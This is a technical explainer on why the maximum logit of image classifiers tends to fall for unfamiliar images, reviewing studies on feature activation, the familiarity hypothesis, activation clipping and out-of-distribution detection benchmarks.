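Since the maximum logit tends to be lower for unfamiliar images, a program can flag an image when its maximum logit falls below a threshold. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed this simple detector for classifiers with hundreds of classes, because the highest softmax probability can be low even for a familiar image when some classes are similar. ImageNet has many dog breeds, for example, so a clear photograph of a dog may get high logits for several of them. If two breeds tie at 12 and the other 998 logits are 0, the highest probability is only about 50%, and a softmax detector might reject the image even though its maximum logit is 12.

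In a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes with 365 classes, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 85.8% over five sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 76.0% for the softmax baseline. On ImageNet, it raised the AUROC from 80% to 87% for Textures and from 79% to 83% for scenes from Places365. But it lowered the AUROC from 89% to 79% for noise images in which every pixel value is randomly 1 or −1, so a fair number of these images must have had high maximum logits. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easier to tell apart, the maximum logit and softmax were practically equal, at 90.22% and 90.08%.

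In later tests on ImageNet, the advantage was smaller or absent. The table gives AUROC values from Liang and colleagues for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and for CLIP's ViT-B/16. NINCO consists of images checked by hand to make sure they contain no ImageNet classes, and OpenImage-O is a varied set of everyday photographs.

| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-50: softmax | ResNet-50: maximum logit | CLIP: softmax | CLIP: maximum logit |
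|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 82.05 | 80.41 | 73.59 | 74.35 |
| iNaturalist | 91.70 | 91.16 | 94.39 | 90.47 |
| Textures | 87.21 | 88.39 | 85.84 | 71.85 |
| OpenImage-O | 88.94 | 89.17 | 91.99 | 88.93 |

For CLIP, the overall level of the logits was higher on Textures than on ImageNet, which made the drop in the maximum logit smaller. The maximum was only 2.10 lower, while the average non-predicted logit was 1.62 higher. Without that rise, the maximum would have been about 3.7 lower. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so it still reflected the whole change in the gap between the maximum and the other logits, but it did not reflect the overall drop on the 2019 noise images.

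The results from Shijo and colleagues' six ImageNet models fit this account. Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, the maximum logit's AUROC ranged from 74.8% for ResNet-50d to 87.6% for Eva. The maximum logit outperformed softmax only in MobileNetV3, by 83.2% to 77.6%. This is also the model whose non-predicted logits tended to fall with the maximum, so a detector that responds to the overall level of the logits should do well there.

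Liang and colleagues propose LogitGap, a score that subtracts the average of the next-highest logits from the maximum logit, so a shift shared by all the logits cancels out. With CLIP, its AUROC averaged 90.8% over iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, compared with 83.8% for the maximum logit. With the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the gain was 0.3 points over five datasets, which suggests that shared shifts matter much less in that network.

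The mean logit alone can be useless for detection. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on networks that label every object in a photograph. These networks turn each logit into a separate yes-or-no probability instead of using a softmax, so adding the same amount to every logit changes the output, and training determines the logits' overall level. The mean logit had an AUROC of 47.9% for a network trained on PASCAL VOC and 55.5% for one trained on MS-COCO, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. The maximum logit scored 90.9% and 90.3%.

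A detector with a good AUROC can still make many errors. In Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 89.9% over six unfamiliar datasets, about the same as softmax. But when the threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 48% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 37% for softmax and 35% for LogitGap.

Training also affects how well the maximum logit detects unfamiliar images. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, and the maximum logit reached an average AUROC of 94.4% over six datasets. When they repeated the training with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and splits the label between their classes, the network became slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, but the AUROC fell to 86.6%, below that of softmax.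 They suggest that splitting the label lowers the network's highest activations, which would leave less room for unfamiliar images to score lower.

### Novel classes that resemble known ones

The CIFAR-10 measurements suggest that images more similar to the training data get higher maximum logits. CIFAR-100, which contains the same kind of small object photographs as CIFAR-10, had a maximum logit of 7.69, much closer to CIFAR-10's 9.02 than SVHN's 5.51 was. But the datasets differ in both content and style, so a better test varies how closely new classes resemble the known ones within a single kind of image.

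Wang and colleagues ran such a test with a benchmark that sorts novel classes into easy ones, which differ clearly from the known classes, and hard ones, which resemble them. The benchmark uses labeled attributes to sort the bird, car and aircraft classes. They used a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy and scored each image by its maximum logit.

| Known classes | AUROC, easy novel classes | AUROC, hard novel classes |
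|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.28 | 75.05 |
| Birds | 88.29 | 79.33 |
| Cars | 94.03 | 82.24 |
| Aircraft | 90.65 | 82.55 |

The maximum logit separated hard classes less well in all four cases, by 5 to 12 points. A low maximum logit can also mean that a known object appears in an unusual form. When Wang and colleagues used the maximum logit to separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from paintings, toys and sculptures of ImageNet classes, the AUROC was 86.7%, higher than for either group of novel ImageNet classes.

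In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used the biological family tree to measure how similar new species are to known ones. They trained one ResNet-50 on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, then tested both on species they had held back. The distance of a new species is the number of steps up the tree to the first group it shares with a known species. A new species at distance 1 is in the same genus as a known one, while a new species at distance 7 is a plant or fungus. They trained both networks from random weights because a pretrained network might already have learned some of the new species.

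For new species in a known genus, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Detection generally improved when the new species were more distantly related to the known ones. Lang and colleagues describe a "familiarity trap", in which a new species looks so much like a known one that the network assigns it to that species with high confidence. The maximum logit hardly falls because the image still contains most of what the network has learned to recognize.

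Two changes to the training were also meant to reduce the trap. The first discouraged the network from learning features that identify broader groups such as genus and family. It moved the new bird species further from their closest known relatives in feature space and raised the AUROC from 68.0% to 69.9%. The second encouraged those features and pulled the new species closer to their relatives, yet it also raised the AUROC, to 69.3%. Distance between species in feature space therefore doesn't fully explain how far the maximum logit falls.

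A test on birds gives similar results for the logits as a whole. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares the length of the logit vector, the square root of the sum of the squared logits, for known and unknown birds. In a network that had never trained on unfamiliar images, the lengths for the two groups largely overlapped. Extra training with unfamiliar images pushed the logits for such images closer to zero. Length doesn't distinguish positive from negative logits, so this result doesn't show whether the minimum rose or fell.

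The number of known classes probably matters for a related reason. When Liang and colleagues gave CLIP the texts for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes instead of all 1,000, the maximum logit's average AUROC on the same three unfamiliar datasets rose from 77.0% to 90.1%. With fewer classes, a new object is less likely to resemble one of them. The highest of 100 scores also tends to be lower than the highest of 1,000, even when no class matches the image well. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

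Greater biological distance didn't always make detection easier. In Lang and colleagues' test, performance dropped between distance 6 (other animals) and distance 7 (plants and fungi). They suspect that the networks had often seen plants in the background of bird and insect photographs. If so, a picture of a fern contains patterns the networks have already learned, even though ferns are only distantly related to birds.

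## Weak feature activation on unfamiliar images

Aigrain and Detyniecki's explanation applies to images with few of the features the network has learned to detect, the opposite of the fern case. Later experiments that measured activations directly in other networks support the explanation fairly well for the maximum logit but not for the minimum.

### From missing patterns to lower logits

Suppose a classifier sorts images into dogs, birds and cars, and has three features that respond to fur, beaks and wheels. Each class has a weight of 2 for its own feature and −1 for the other two. In a photograph of a dog, the fur activation is 4, the beak activation is 0.5 and the wheel activation is 0. The logit for "dog" is then 2 × 4 − 0.5 − 0 = 7.5.

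Now the classifier gets a photograph of a teapot. The classifier has no features for handles or lids, so those parts add nothing to any logit. The spout looks a little like a beak, so the beak feature has an activation of 1, while the fur and wheel features reach 0.5 each. The maximum logit is the one for "bird", at 2 × 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. It has fallen from 7.5 because none of the features that the classes weight positively activated strongly.

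The other logits are higher for the teapot than for the dog photograph. In the dog photograph, the strong fur activation raised "dog" and lowered "bird" and "car" to −3 and −4.5. The teapot activates the fur feature only weakly, which lowers them less, so the two lowest logits are both −0.5.

Adding 2 to every weight changes this. Each class then has a weight of 4 for its own feature and 1 for the others, but the probabilities stay the same for every image.

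| Weights (own feature, others) | Image | "Dog" | "Bird" | "Car" | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1 | Dog | 7.5 | −3 | −4.5 | 7.5 | −4.5 |
| 2, −1 | Teapot | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4, 1 | Dog | 16.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| 4, 1 | Teapot | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

With the larger weights, every activation raises every logit, so the teapot's weaker activations lower both the maximum and the minimum. Depending on the average class weight vector, weak activations can therefore produce either the pattern in the 2019 digit classifier or the one in Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, where the non-predicted logits rose.

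### Fewer active features

Dietterich and Guyer call this account the familiarity hypothesis. They claim that the maximum logit can be used to detect novel objects mainly because familiar features are missing from the image, rather than because the network detects anything new in it. In the example, the classifier's features for fur, wheels and beaks activate less than usual, and it never detects the teapot's handle.

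Part of their evidence comes from earlier measurements of the feature norm, the length of the feature vector. Leaving out the bias, a logit equals

feature norm × length of the class weight vector × cosine of the angle between the two vectors

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a small convolutional network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Dietterich and Guyer reproduce the paper's plot of the feature norm during training, in which the four novel classes end up with much shorter feature vectors than the six known ones.

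Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that vector length can also be used to detect unfamiliar images in a network trained without class labels. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar output vectors for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar ones for different images. Their result is not direct evidence about logits, because it concerns these output vectors rather than a classifier's feature vectors. But it suggests that short vectors for unfamiliar images are not limited to softmax classifiers.

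A short feature vector could come from a few missing activations or from a slight weakening of all of them. To find out which, Dietterich and Guyer trained a DenseNet, another convolutional network, on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features whose activation exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 1, images of known classes averaged about 10 such features, compared with about 6 for images of the four novel classes. Novel images had fewer at every threshold except the very lowest. The features that respond strongly to known objects therefore tend to be missing in novel images.

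They repeated the count with ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, and also looked at each activation's contribution to a logit, which is the activation multiplied by its weight. For all ten known classes, among images that the network assigned to the class, the novel ones had fewer large contributions. Differences between the classes' weights can't explain this result, because both groups of images got the same label.

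### Blurring the object

The familiarity hypothesis also implies that the missing features describe the object, not its background. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which people have outlined each object. They treated eight classes as known (airplanes, bicycles, birds, boats, dining tables, dogs, potted plants and trains) and seven as novel (bottles, buses, cars, cats, motorbikes, sofas and TV monitors). PASCAL had only a few thousand suitable photographs, so they added almost 300,000 from matching ImageNet classes.

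The experiment compared every feature's activation on each test image of a known class with its activation on a copy in which the object was strongly blurred and the background left sharp. If blurring a dog reduces a feature's activation, the feature must depend on the dog. A feature whose activation doesn't change may still depend on the dog, because blurring leaves the dog's outline intact and the feature may respond only to that outline.

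They averaged the change over each class's images. They called a feature a presence feature for a class if blurring lowered its activation by more than 0.02 on average, and an absence feature if blurring raised it by more than 0.02. A network can build an absence feature by subtracting a pattern's activation from a large constant in an earlier layer, so that the result is high only when the pattern is missing.

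Each feature also has a positive or negative weight for the class, which gives four types of feature. The last column of the table shows how much each type lowered the maximum logit of one novel image, number 838, compared with the average known image of the class the network assigned to it.

| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight | Class logit when the object is blurred | Drop in the logit of image 838 |
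|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Falls | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Falls | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Rises | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Rises | 0.130 |

In a dog classifier, a fur detector would be a positive presence feature. A detector that activates when there is no fur would be a negative absence feature, since it lowers the "dog" logit. On a novel object, the fur detector should be inactive and the no-fur detector active, and both changes lower the logit.

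The results for image 838 fit this prediction. Positive presence features account for 83% of the combined drop and negative absence features for another 15%. Negative presence features, which count against the class when an object activates them, account for less than 2%. They should have contributed more if the network had rejected the image because it detected something foreign to the class.

Image 838 is an extreme case. Dietterich and Guyer chose it because it had the lowest maximum logit of all 857 novel images. Many of its negative absence features were less active than on known images, which raised the logit, but others lowered it by more. The four sums exclude features that blurring hardly changed, so they don't show how much the background contributed.

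Across all 857 images, positive presence features accounted for nearly all of the variation in the maximum logit, while the other three types changed little. On the novel images with the highest maximum logits, positive presence features were more active than on the average known image, so their effect was the opposite of the one in image 838. The mechanism therefore explains which novel images get low logits, though many novel images do not get low logits.

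Some of this agreement arises because a logit is a sum of contributions, and the largest and most variable terms in a sum usually explain most of the differences. Images of known classes with unusually low maximum logits, such as a dog half hidden behind a sofa, would probably show the same breakdown. Dietterich and Guyer analyzed only novel images, so their experiment shows how the maximum logit falls but not that this kind of fall is specific to novelty.

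### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three further predictions from the hypothesis and tested each of them.

They expected that, if missing class-specific features reveal a novel object, the maximum logit would detect novel classes better than the Mahalanobis method. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the center of the nearest known class. This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies, but it treats a feature the same way for every class. Logits weight features differently for each class, so fur counts heavily for "dog" and little for "car".

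The table gives the AUROC for both, and for the softmax baseline and DICE. DICE keeps the 10% of last-layer weights with the largest average contributions, sets the rest to zero, and scores an image by the sum of its exponentiated logits.

| Known and novel classes | Maximum logit | Softmax | DICE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 88.3 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 and 10 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 54.0 |
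| ImageNette (a small part of ImageNet), 6 and 4 | 81.4 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 45.4 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 easy | 81.8 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 hard | 73.2 | 71.8 | 73.3 | 51.5 |

The Mahalanobis method was close to guessing on most of these tests. This may be because it detects novel images by their distance from everything else. In a plot of the CIFAR-10 network's feature vectors, training had pulled the known classes away from the center into six separate clusters, while the novel images mostly stayed near the center, where such a method has trouble detecting them.

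The DICE column may be better evidence for the hypothesis, although Dietterich and Guyer included it to check whether DICE improves detection. DICE removes all negative weights and most of the small positive ones, yet its AUROC stays within about 4 points of the maximum logit's. So the strongest positive contributions carry most of the information about whether a class is novel. The two methods also score images differently, so the comparison is inexact.

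They next predicted that hiding a known object would make it look novel. To test this, they reused the PASCAL images and applied a strong blur, which hides most of an object. With sharp images, the maximum logit separated known from novel classes with an AUROC of 67.1%. When they blurred the known objects and left the novel ones sharp, the AUROC fell to 54.0%, only a little better than guessing, because the two groups now had similar maximum logits. The hypothesis implies this result, since blurring removes familiar patterns without adding an unfamiliar object. For the same reason, they expect a photograph with a familiar object next to a novel one to keep a high maximum logit.

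They also predicted that training on additional classes would help by giving the network more informative features for the known classes. They compared a network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes with one trained on the same ten plus 80 others, and tested both on ten further classes that neither had seen. For both networks, they took the maximum over only the ten original logits. The additional classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, and some features had become more specialized. Five features in the 90-class network were active on 2% or less of the known images, whereas every feature in the ten-class network was active on at least 20%.

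This result is weaker evidence than the blurring test, because almost any explanation would predict it. The second network was also trained on photographs from nine times as many classes, which tends to improve a classifier in general. Vaze and colleagues found that better classifiers are usually better at detecting novel classes. Across the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.95. On ImageNet, where they compared very different architectures, it was 0.88 for hard novel classes and 0.63 for easy ones.

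### Inside the feature maps

Aigrain and Detyniecki wrote of weakly activated feature maps, but many classifiers reduce each of these grids to its average before the last layer. In a map with 49 cells, a strong match that produces an activation of 9.8 in one cell and zeros elsewhere gives an average of 0.2, and so does a faint activation of 0.2 in every cell. The last layer therefore receives the same value for a clear match in one place as for a vague response across the whole image.

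In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) measured the average, standard deviation and maximum of each feature map. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, all three were higher for ImageNet photographs than for images from the Textures dataset in most of the maps. This comes close to directly testing what Aigrain and Detyniecki had assumed, although the network is far larger and the paper plots only one of its unfamiliar datasets.

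In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, familiar images and Textures consistently differed more in the maximum of a feature map than in its average. This is weak evidence on its own, because a map's maximum is never smaller than its average, and differences on a larger scale tend to be larger. The detection results are more convincing. Hassan and colleagues replaced each average with the map's maximum and ran DICE on the new feature vector. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of unfamiliar images that DICE wrongly accepted fell from 30.9% to 10.5%, averaged over six datasets. When they combined the same replacement with SCALE, a detector that rescales the features, it did not help a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the share went from 24.8% to 25.1%.

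In EfficientNet-B0, a compact network that uses a smoother activation function than ReLU, the averages of the feature maps hardly separated ImageNet from Textures, while the standard deviations and maxima separated them clearly. The network responds differently to the two kinds of image, but averaging removes most of that difference before the last layer, so little of it can affect the logits. The detection results are consistent with this. A score based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which follows their overall level, had an average AUROC of 75.6%, compared with 82.5% for softmax.

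Hassan and colleagues also offer a proof that a wider gap in activations between familiar and unfamiliar images leads to a wider gap in logits. They assume that each class's weights sum to at least zero, and point out that adding a constant to every weight can always ensure this without changing the probabilities. However, adding a constant does change the logit gap. In the dog, bird and car classifier, adding 2 to every weight widened the drop in the maximum logit from 6.5 to 11.5. The proof also assumes that the activation gap widens by the same amount in every feature, and there is no reason to expect this in real networks.

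### Why training lengthens the feature vectors of known images

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the true class's logit rises further above the others, and it never reaches zero. If the other logits are all equal, the true class's logit must be 6.8 higher to give a probability of 99% with ten classes, and 9.1 higher with 90.

Again leaving out biases, the lead over another class equals the dot product of the feature vector with the difference between the two class weight vectors, so it can't exceed the feature norm times the length of that difference. If the difference has a length of 2, a lead of 6.8 requires a feature norm of at least 3.4. Training could also lengthen the class weight vectors, but weight decay limits how far they can grow. Kang and colleagues prove a similar bound for all layers of a simplified deep network with two classes. If the network classifies every training example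 by a certain margin and no layer can stretch its input too much, the average feature norm on images like the training data must grow at least in proportion to the margin.

One can also see the lengthening in a single training step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector is the sum of the class weight vectors, each multiplied by p_k − y_k. A step against the gradient therefore moves the feature vector in the direction

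weight vector of the true class − probability-weighted average of all class weight vectors

In the toy digit classifier with the weight vectors (1.5, 1.5), (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5), the direction for the image of a "3" with the feature vector (3, 1) is (0.065, 0.071), so both activations rise. In general, the dot product of this direction with the feature vector equals the true class's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits. This is positive whenever the true class has the highest logit and at least one other logit is lower, so each small step would make the feature vector of a correctly classified image longer.

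Training changes weights that all images share, so it lengthens an unfamiliar image's feature vector too, but only to the extent that the image contains the same patterns as the training images. In Dietterich and Guyer's test of additional classes, the average activation of known images rose from 0.34 with ten training classes to 0.51 with 90, as this account would suggest. Dietterich and Guyer believe the cause is the high logits that cross-entropy requires.

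Contrastive learning needs a different explanation. The loss used by Tack and colleagues compares images by cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of the vectors, so lengthening a vector without turning it doesn't change the loss. Their suggestion that longer vectors are an easy way to reduce the loss therefore can't fully explain the longer vectors. A more likely reason is that the gradient of such a loss must be at right angles to the vector, and a step at right angles makes the vector slightly longer. A vector of length 5 that moves by 1 at a right angle ends up with a length of about 5.1. The vectors of images that resemble the training data would have gone through many such steps.

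### Drift toward a constant output

Kang and colleagues found that when the image provided no signal, their classifiers predicted roughly the class frequencies, which are the best constant prediction for a classifier. They propose that neural networks in general drift toward their best constant prediction as images become less familiar.

The experiments testing this idea covered eight datasets, seven of images and one of written product reviews, and used convolutional networks and a transformer. Each test set's unfamiliarity was scored by how well a simple model could learn to distinguish it from the training data, from 0.5 if the model could not tell the two apart to 1 if it always could. Across the datasets, the network's predictions were on average closer to the best constant prediction when the test set was easier to distinguish from the training data.

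For an ordinary classifier, this result alone could mean that the outputs shrink toward zero, since logits that are all zero also give equal probabilities. Kang and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by training networks to predict a value along with its uncertainty. For these networks, the best constant prediction has high uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty rose as the images became less familiar. If the outputs had only shrunk toward zero, the predicted uncertainty would have fallen.

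Another experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how the drift can affect class scores other than the maximum. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the correct class, −4 for any wrong class and 0 for declining to answer. They used squared error as the training loss, which, unlike cross-entropy, fixes the absolute level of the scores. For a clear photograph of a car, a perfect network would output 1 for "car" and −4 for each of the other nine classes. The best constant output for each class is its average reward, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As they added noise to photographs of cars, the average predictions approached −3.5 for every class. Moving all the way from perfect scores to −3.5 would lower the highest class score by 4.5 and raise each of the others by 0.5, leaving the sum of all ten at −35. These scores are predicted rewards, not logits,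 but they follow the same pattern as the logits in a classifier whose average class weight vector is zero.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift in the network's outputs to two changes inside the network. They rotated MNIST digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, then measured the size of the signal after each layer multiplied its input by its weights. In the later layers, the signal shrank as the images were rotated further or made noisier, and this shrinkage increased from layer to layer. With less signal from the image, the constants in the network made up more of the output.

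A trained layer responds mainly to a few combinations of its inputs. They also found that the activations of familiar images largely follow these combinations, while those of stranger images do so less. Suppose a layer has the weights (1, −1). Activations of 3 and 1 produce an output of 2, but activations of 2 and 2 produce 0, even though the two vectors are almost equally long. An image can therefore activate many features at an early layer and still leave little signal at the end of the network. This adds to the familiarity hypothesis, which describes only the final features and does not explain why so few of them respond. They saw similar behavior in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet when they tested it on sketches and artistic renderings of ImageNet classes.

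Kang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect weak activation in deep networks. In a simplified setting with two classes, ReLU activations and no biases, training with very small steps leads each layer of a deep, wide network to respond almost entirely to a single direction in its input. If an image's signal has almost no component along that direction at any one layer, the final output is close to zero. They consider this likely for unfamiliar images, because training never adjusts the network to them, but the theorem does not prove it.

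The drift experiments mostly used known classes in an unusual form, such as blurred photographs, sketches or new subtypes of a familiar animal. They are therefore better evidence about strange-looking images than about new kinds of object. Dietterich and Guyer's results are more relevant to new kinds of object. The drift also didn't occur for all strange-looking images. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, specks of noise made the internal activations stronger.

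## Unfamiliar images that activate features strongly or in the wrong combination

Noise strengthened the activations in the age-estimating network, and unfamiliar images can do the same in ordinary classifiers. As an image's pixel values are multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the gaps between the logits grow without limit. Some photographs of unfamiliar objects also activate a few features far more strongly than familiar photographs usually do. Whether the maximum logit falls therefore depends on the overall strength of the activations, which features are active, and how the last layer weights them.

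### Making the pixel values larger

As long as no ReLU in the network switches between passing its value on and replacing it with zero, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

logit k = v_k · x + a_k

Here x is the list of pixel values, and v_k and a_k follow from the network's weights. The ReLUs have only finitely many on-off combinations, so they divide the possible inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own v_k and a_k.

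Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this to work out what happens when one multiplies every pixel value by a growing factor α. The scaled images lie on a straight line, and a straight line can't leave one of these regions and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them. From then on,

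logit k = α × (v_k · x) + a_k

Hein and colleagues' theorem assumes that no two classes have the same v_k within a region. They consider this condition very weak because a normally trained network would hardly violate it. Under this assumption, the highest softmax probability approaches 100% as α grows for almost every starting image. The exceptions are images for which two classes tie for the highest v_k · x. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU activations and average or maximum pooling.

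The theorem is about confidence, and the maximum logit doesn't have to rise with confidence. If v_k · x is −1, −2 and −3 for three classes and the constants are zero, multiplying x by 10 gives logits of −10, −20 and −30. The confidence is above 99.99%, but the maximum logit has fallen from −1 to −10. This can't happen if the average class weight vector is zero, because the mean logit is then the same for every image and the values of v_k · x must add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative, so as α grows, the maximum logit rises without limit and the minimum falls without limit.

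Real pixel values have a fixed range, usually written as 0 to 1, so the scaling factor α can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that this keeps the theorem from applying directly to images, so they generated uniform noise images and looked for the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. They then repeated the experiment with the scaled images clipped to the 0 to 1 range.

| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Clipped images with over 95% confidence |
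|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |

Multiplying a noise image by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values past 1. After clipping, the image is mostly white with some darker, colored specks. It is a valid image that looks nothing like a CIFAR-10 photograph, but the classifier still labels it with confidence.

High confidence also implies a high maximum logit if the mean logit is zero. With ten classes and a confidence of p, the maximum must then be at least

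0.9 × ln(9p / (1 − p))

This is 4.6 for a confidence of 95% and 8.2 for 99.9%. Hein and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with SGD, momentum and weight decay, so its mean logit was probably close to zero. Familiar images had an average maximum logit of 9.02 in the CIFAR-10 network of Liang and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that scaled noise can produce maximum logits about as high as those of real photographs.

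Noise can also produce high confidence without scaling. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 82.5% on smoothed noise, compared with 94.9% on CIFAR-10. When Hein and colleagues changed each pixel of the noise by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence, the average reached 100%, although the images still looked like noise.

Training can suppress much of this effect within the normal pixel range. Hein and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. The share of clipped images with over 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Without clipping, the network still reached 99.9% confidence, but the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

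A different architecture can prevent the growth. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink as the image moves away from each training image, so every logit approaches zero when the image is far from all the training images. Aigrain and Detyniecki's intuition that unfamiliar images must activate a network weakly is therefore correct for this architecture, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for a ReLU network.

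These results are compatible with the drift toward a constant output that Kang and colleagues measured. Multiplying the pixel values by α keeps their proportions, so any pattern the network detects in the image gets stronger. Rotating a digit or adding noise to a photograph changes the proportions and can destroy those patterns.

### A few very strong features

Ordinary photographs can also produce unusually strong activations. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) measured the average activation of each final feature in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and on nature photographs from iNaturalist. The averages were nearly the same for every feature on ImageNet but varied much more on iNaturalist, where a few features had far higher averages than the rest. Images of scenes and textures produced similarly uneven averages.

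Some of this unevenness may come from the choice of datasets. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include animals, tools and vehicles, so a feature's strong activations on one class are averaged with weak activations on many others. Nature photographs have more in common and may keep activating the same features. Activations for a single ImageNet class might therefore look uneven too.

Removing the peaks better tests how much they affect the logits. ReAct caps every activation at a limit c, then computes the logits as usual. Sun and colleagues set c at different percentiles of the activations on ImageNet. They scored each image by the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated logits. The table shows averages over four unfamiliar datasets.

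| Clipping limit | c | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted (at 95% of familiar ones) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.2% | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99th percentile | 2.25 | 90.5% | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95th percentile | 1.50 | 92.4% | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th percentile | 1.00 | 93.0% | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80th percentile | 0.72 | 89.5% | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th percentile | 0.50 | 74.1% | 74.6% | 67.1% |

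Clipping at the 99th percentile changes only 1% of the activations on familiar images, but it raises the AUROC by more than 4 points. Very strong activations must therefore have contributed more to the scores of unfamiliar images than to those of familiar ones. Clipping below the 90th percentile also removes too much of what distinguishes familiar images, so detection gets worse.

An image can produce such peaks and still activate features more weakly on average. Suppose a class has a weight of 1 for six of ten features and 0 for the other four. A familiar image activates those six features at 1 and the other four at 0. An unfamiliar image activates one of the six at 4 and the other nine features at 0.1.

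| Image | Average activation | Feature norm | Logit | Logit after clipping at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 | 2.45 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.49 | 4.01 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The unfamiliar image has a lower average activation and a lower logit. Its feature vector is longer, though, because squaring gives the single strong activation a large influence on the length. Without that activation, its logit would be much lower.

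Measurements on ImageNet networks are consistent with this. In Hassan and colleagues' ResNet-50, most feature maps were less active on textures than on ImageNet photographs, though a few could still have been much more active. In Sun and colleagues' test, the AUROC was already 86.2% before clipping, so although the peaks raised the scores of unfamiliar images, they usually didn't raise them to the level of familiar images.

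Peaks seem to matter less in classifiers with few classes. When Sun and colleagues applied the same clipping to ResNet-18 networks, AUROC rose from 93.6% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.8% to 87.5% on CIFAR-100. This may explain why Dietterich and Guyer's six-class network had fewer strong activations on novel images even at high thresholds.

Sun and colleagues also analyze clipping mathematically. They assume that familiar and unfamiliar images have the same most common activation, but that activations for unfamiliar images vary more and have a longer upper tail. Clipping then lowers activations more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. But under these assumptions, unfamiliar images also have a higher average activation before clipping. The analysis can therefore explain why clipping helps, but not why the logits of unfamiliar images were low before clipping.

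Batch normalization may be one reason unfamiliar images activate some features very strongly, because it rescales activations with averages and standard deviations from the training images. If a feature's activation averages 0.2 on the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an unfamiliar image raises it to 1, batch normalization turns it into (1 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 8. The result is this large because the activation varied so little during training.

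To test this, Sun and colleagues recomputed the averages and standard deviations on iNaturalist images. The peaks disappeared and the AUROC rose from 90.0% to 99.6%. The disappearance of the peaks is largely automatic, since batch normalization is designed to put features on a common scale for whichever images supply the statistics. The method also requires a batch of images already known to be unfamiliar. Two other kinds of normalization also produced uneven activations, so batch normalization can't be the only cause.

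### Length and direction

A logit is the product of the feature norm, the length of the class weight vector and the cosine of the angle between the feature and weight vectors. The overall strength of the activations affects only the feature norm, while the cosine depends on their proportions. *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Xiang, 2023) tested the norm and the cosine separately, leaving out the lengths of the class weight vectors, which are almost equal by the end of training.

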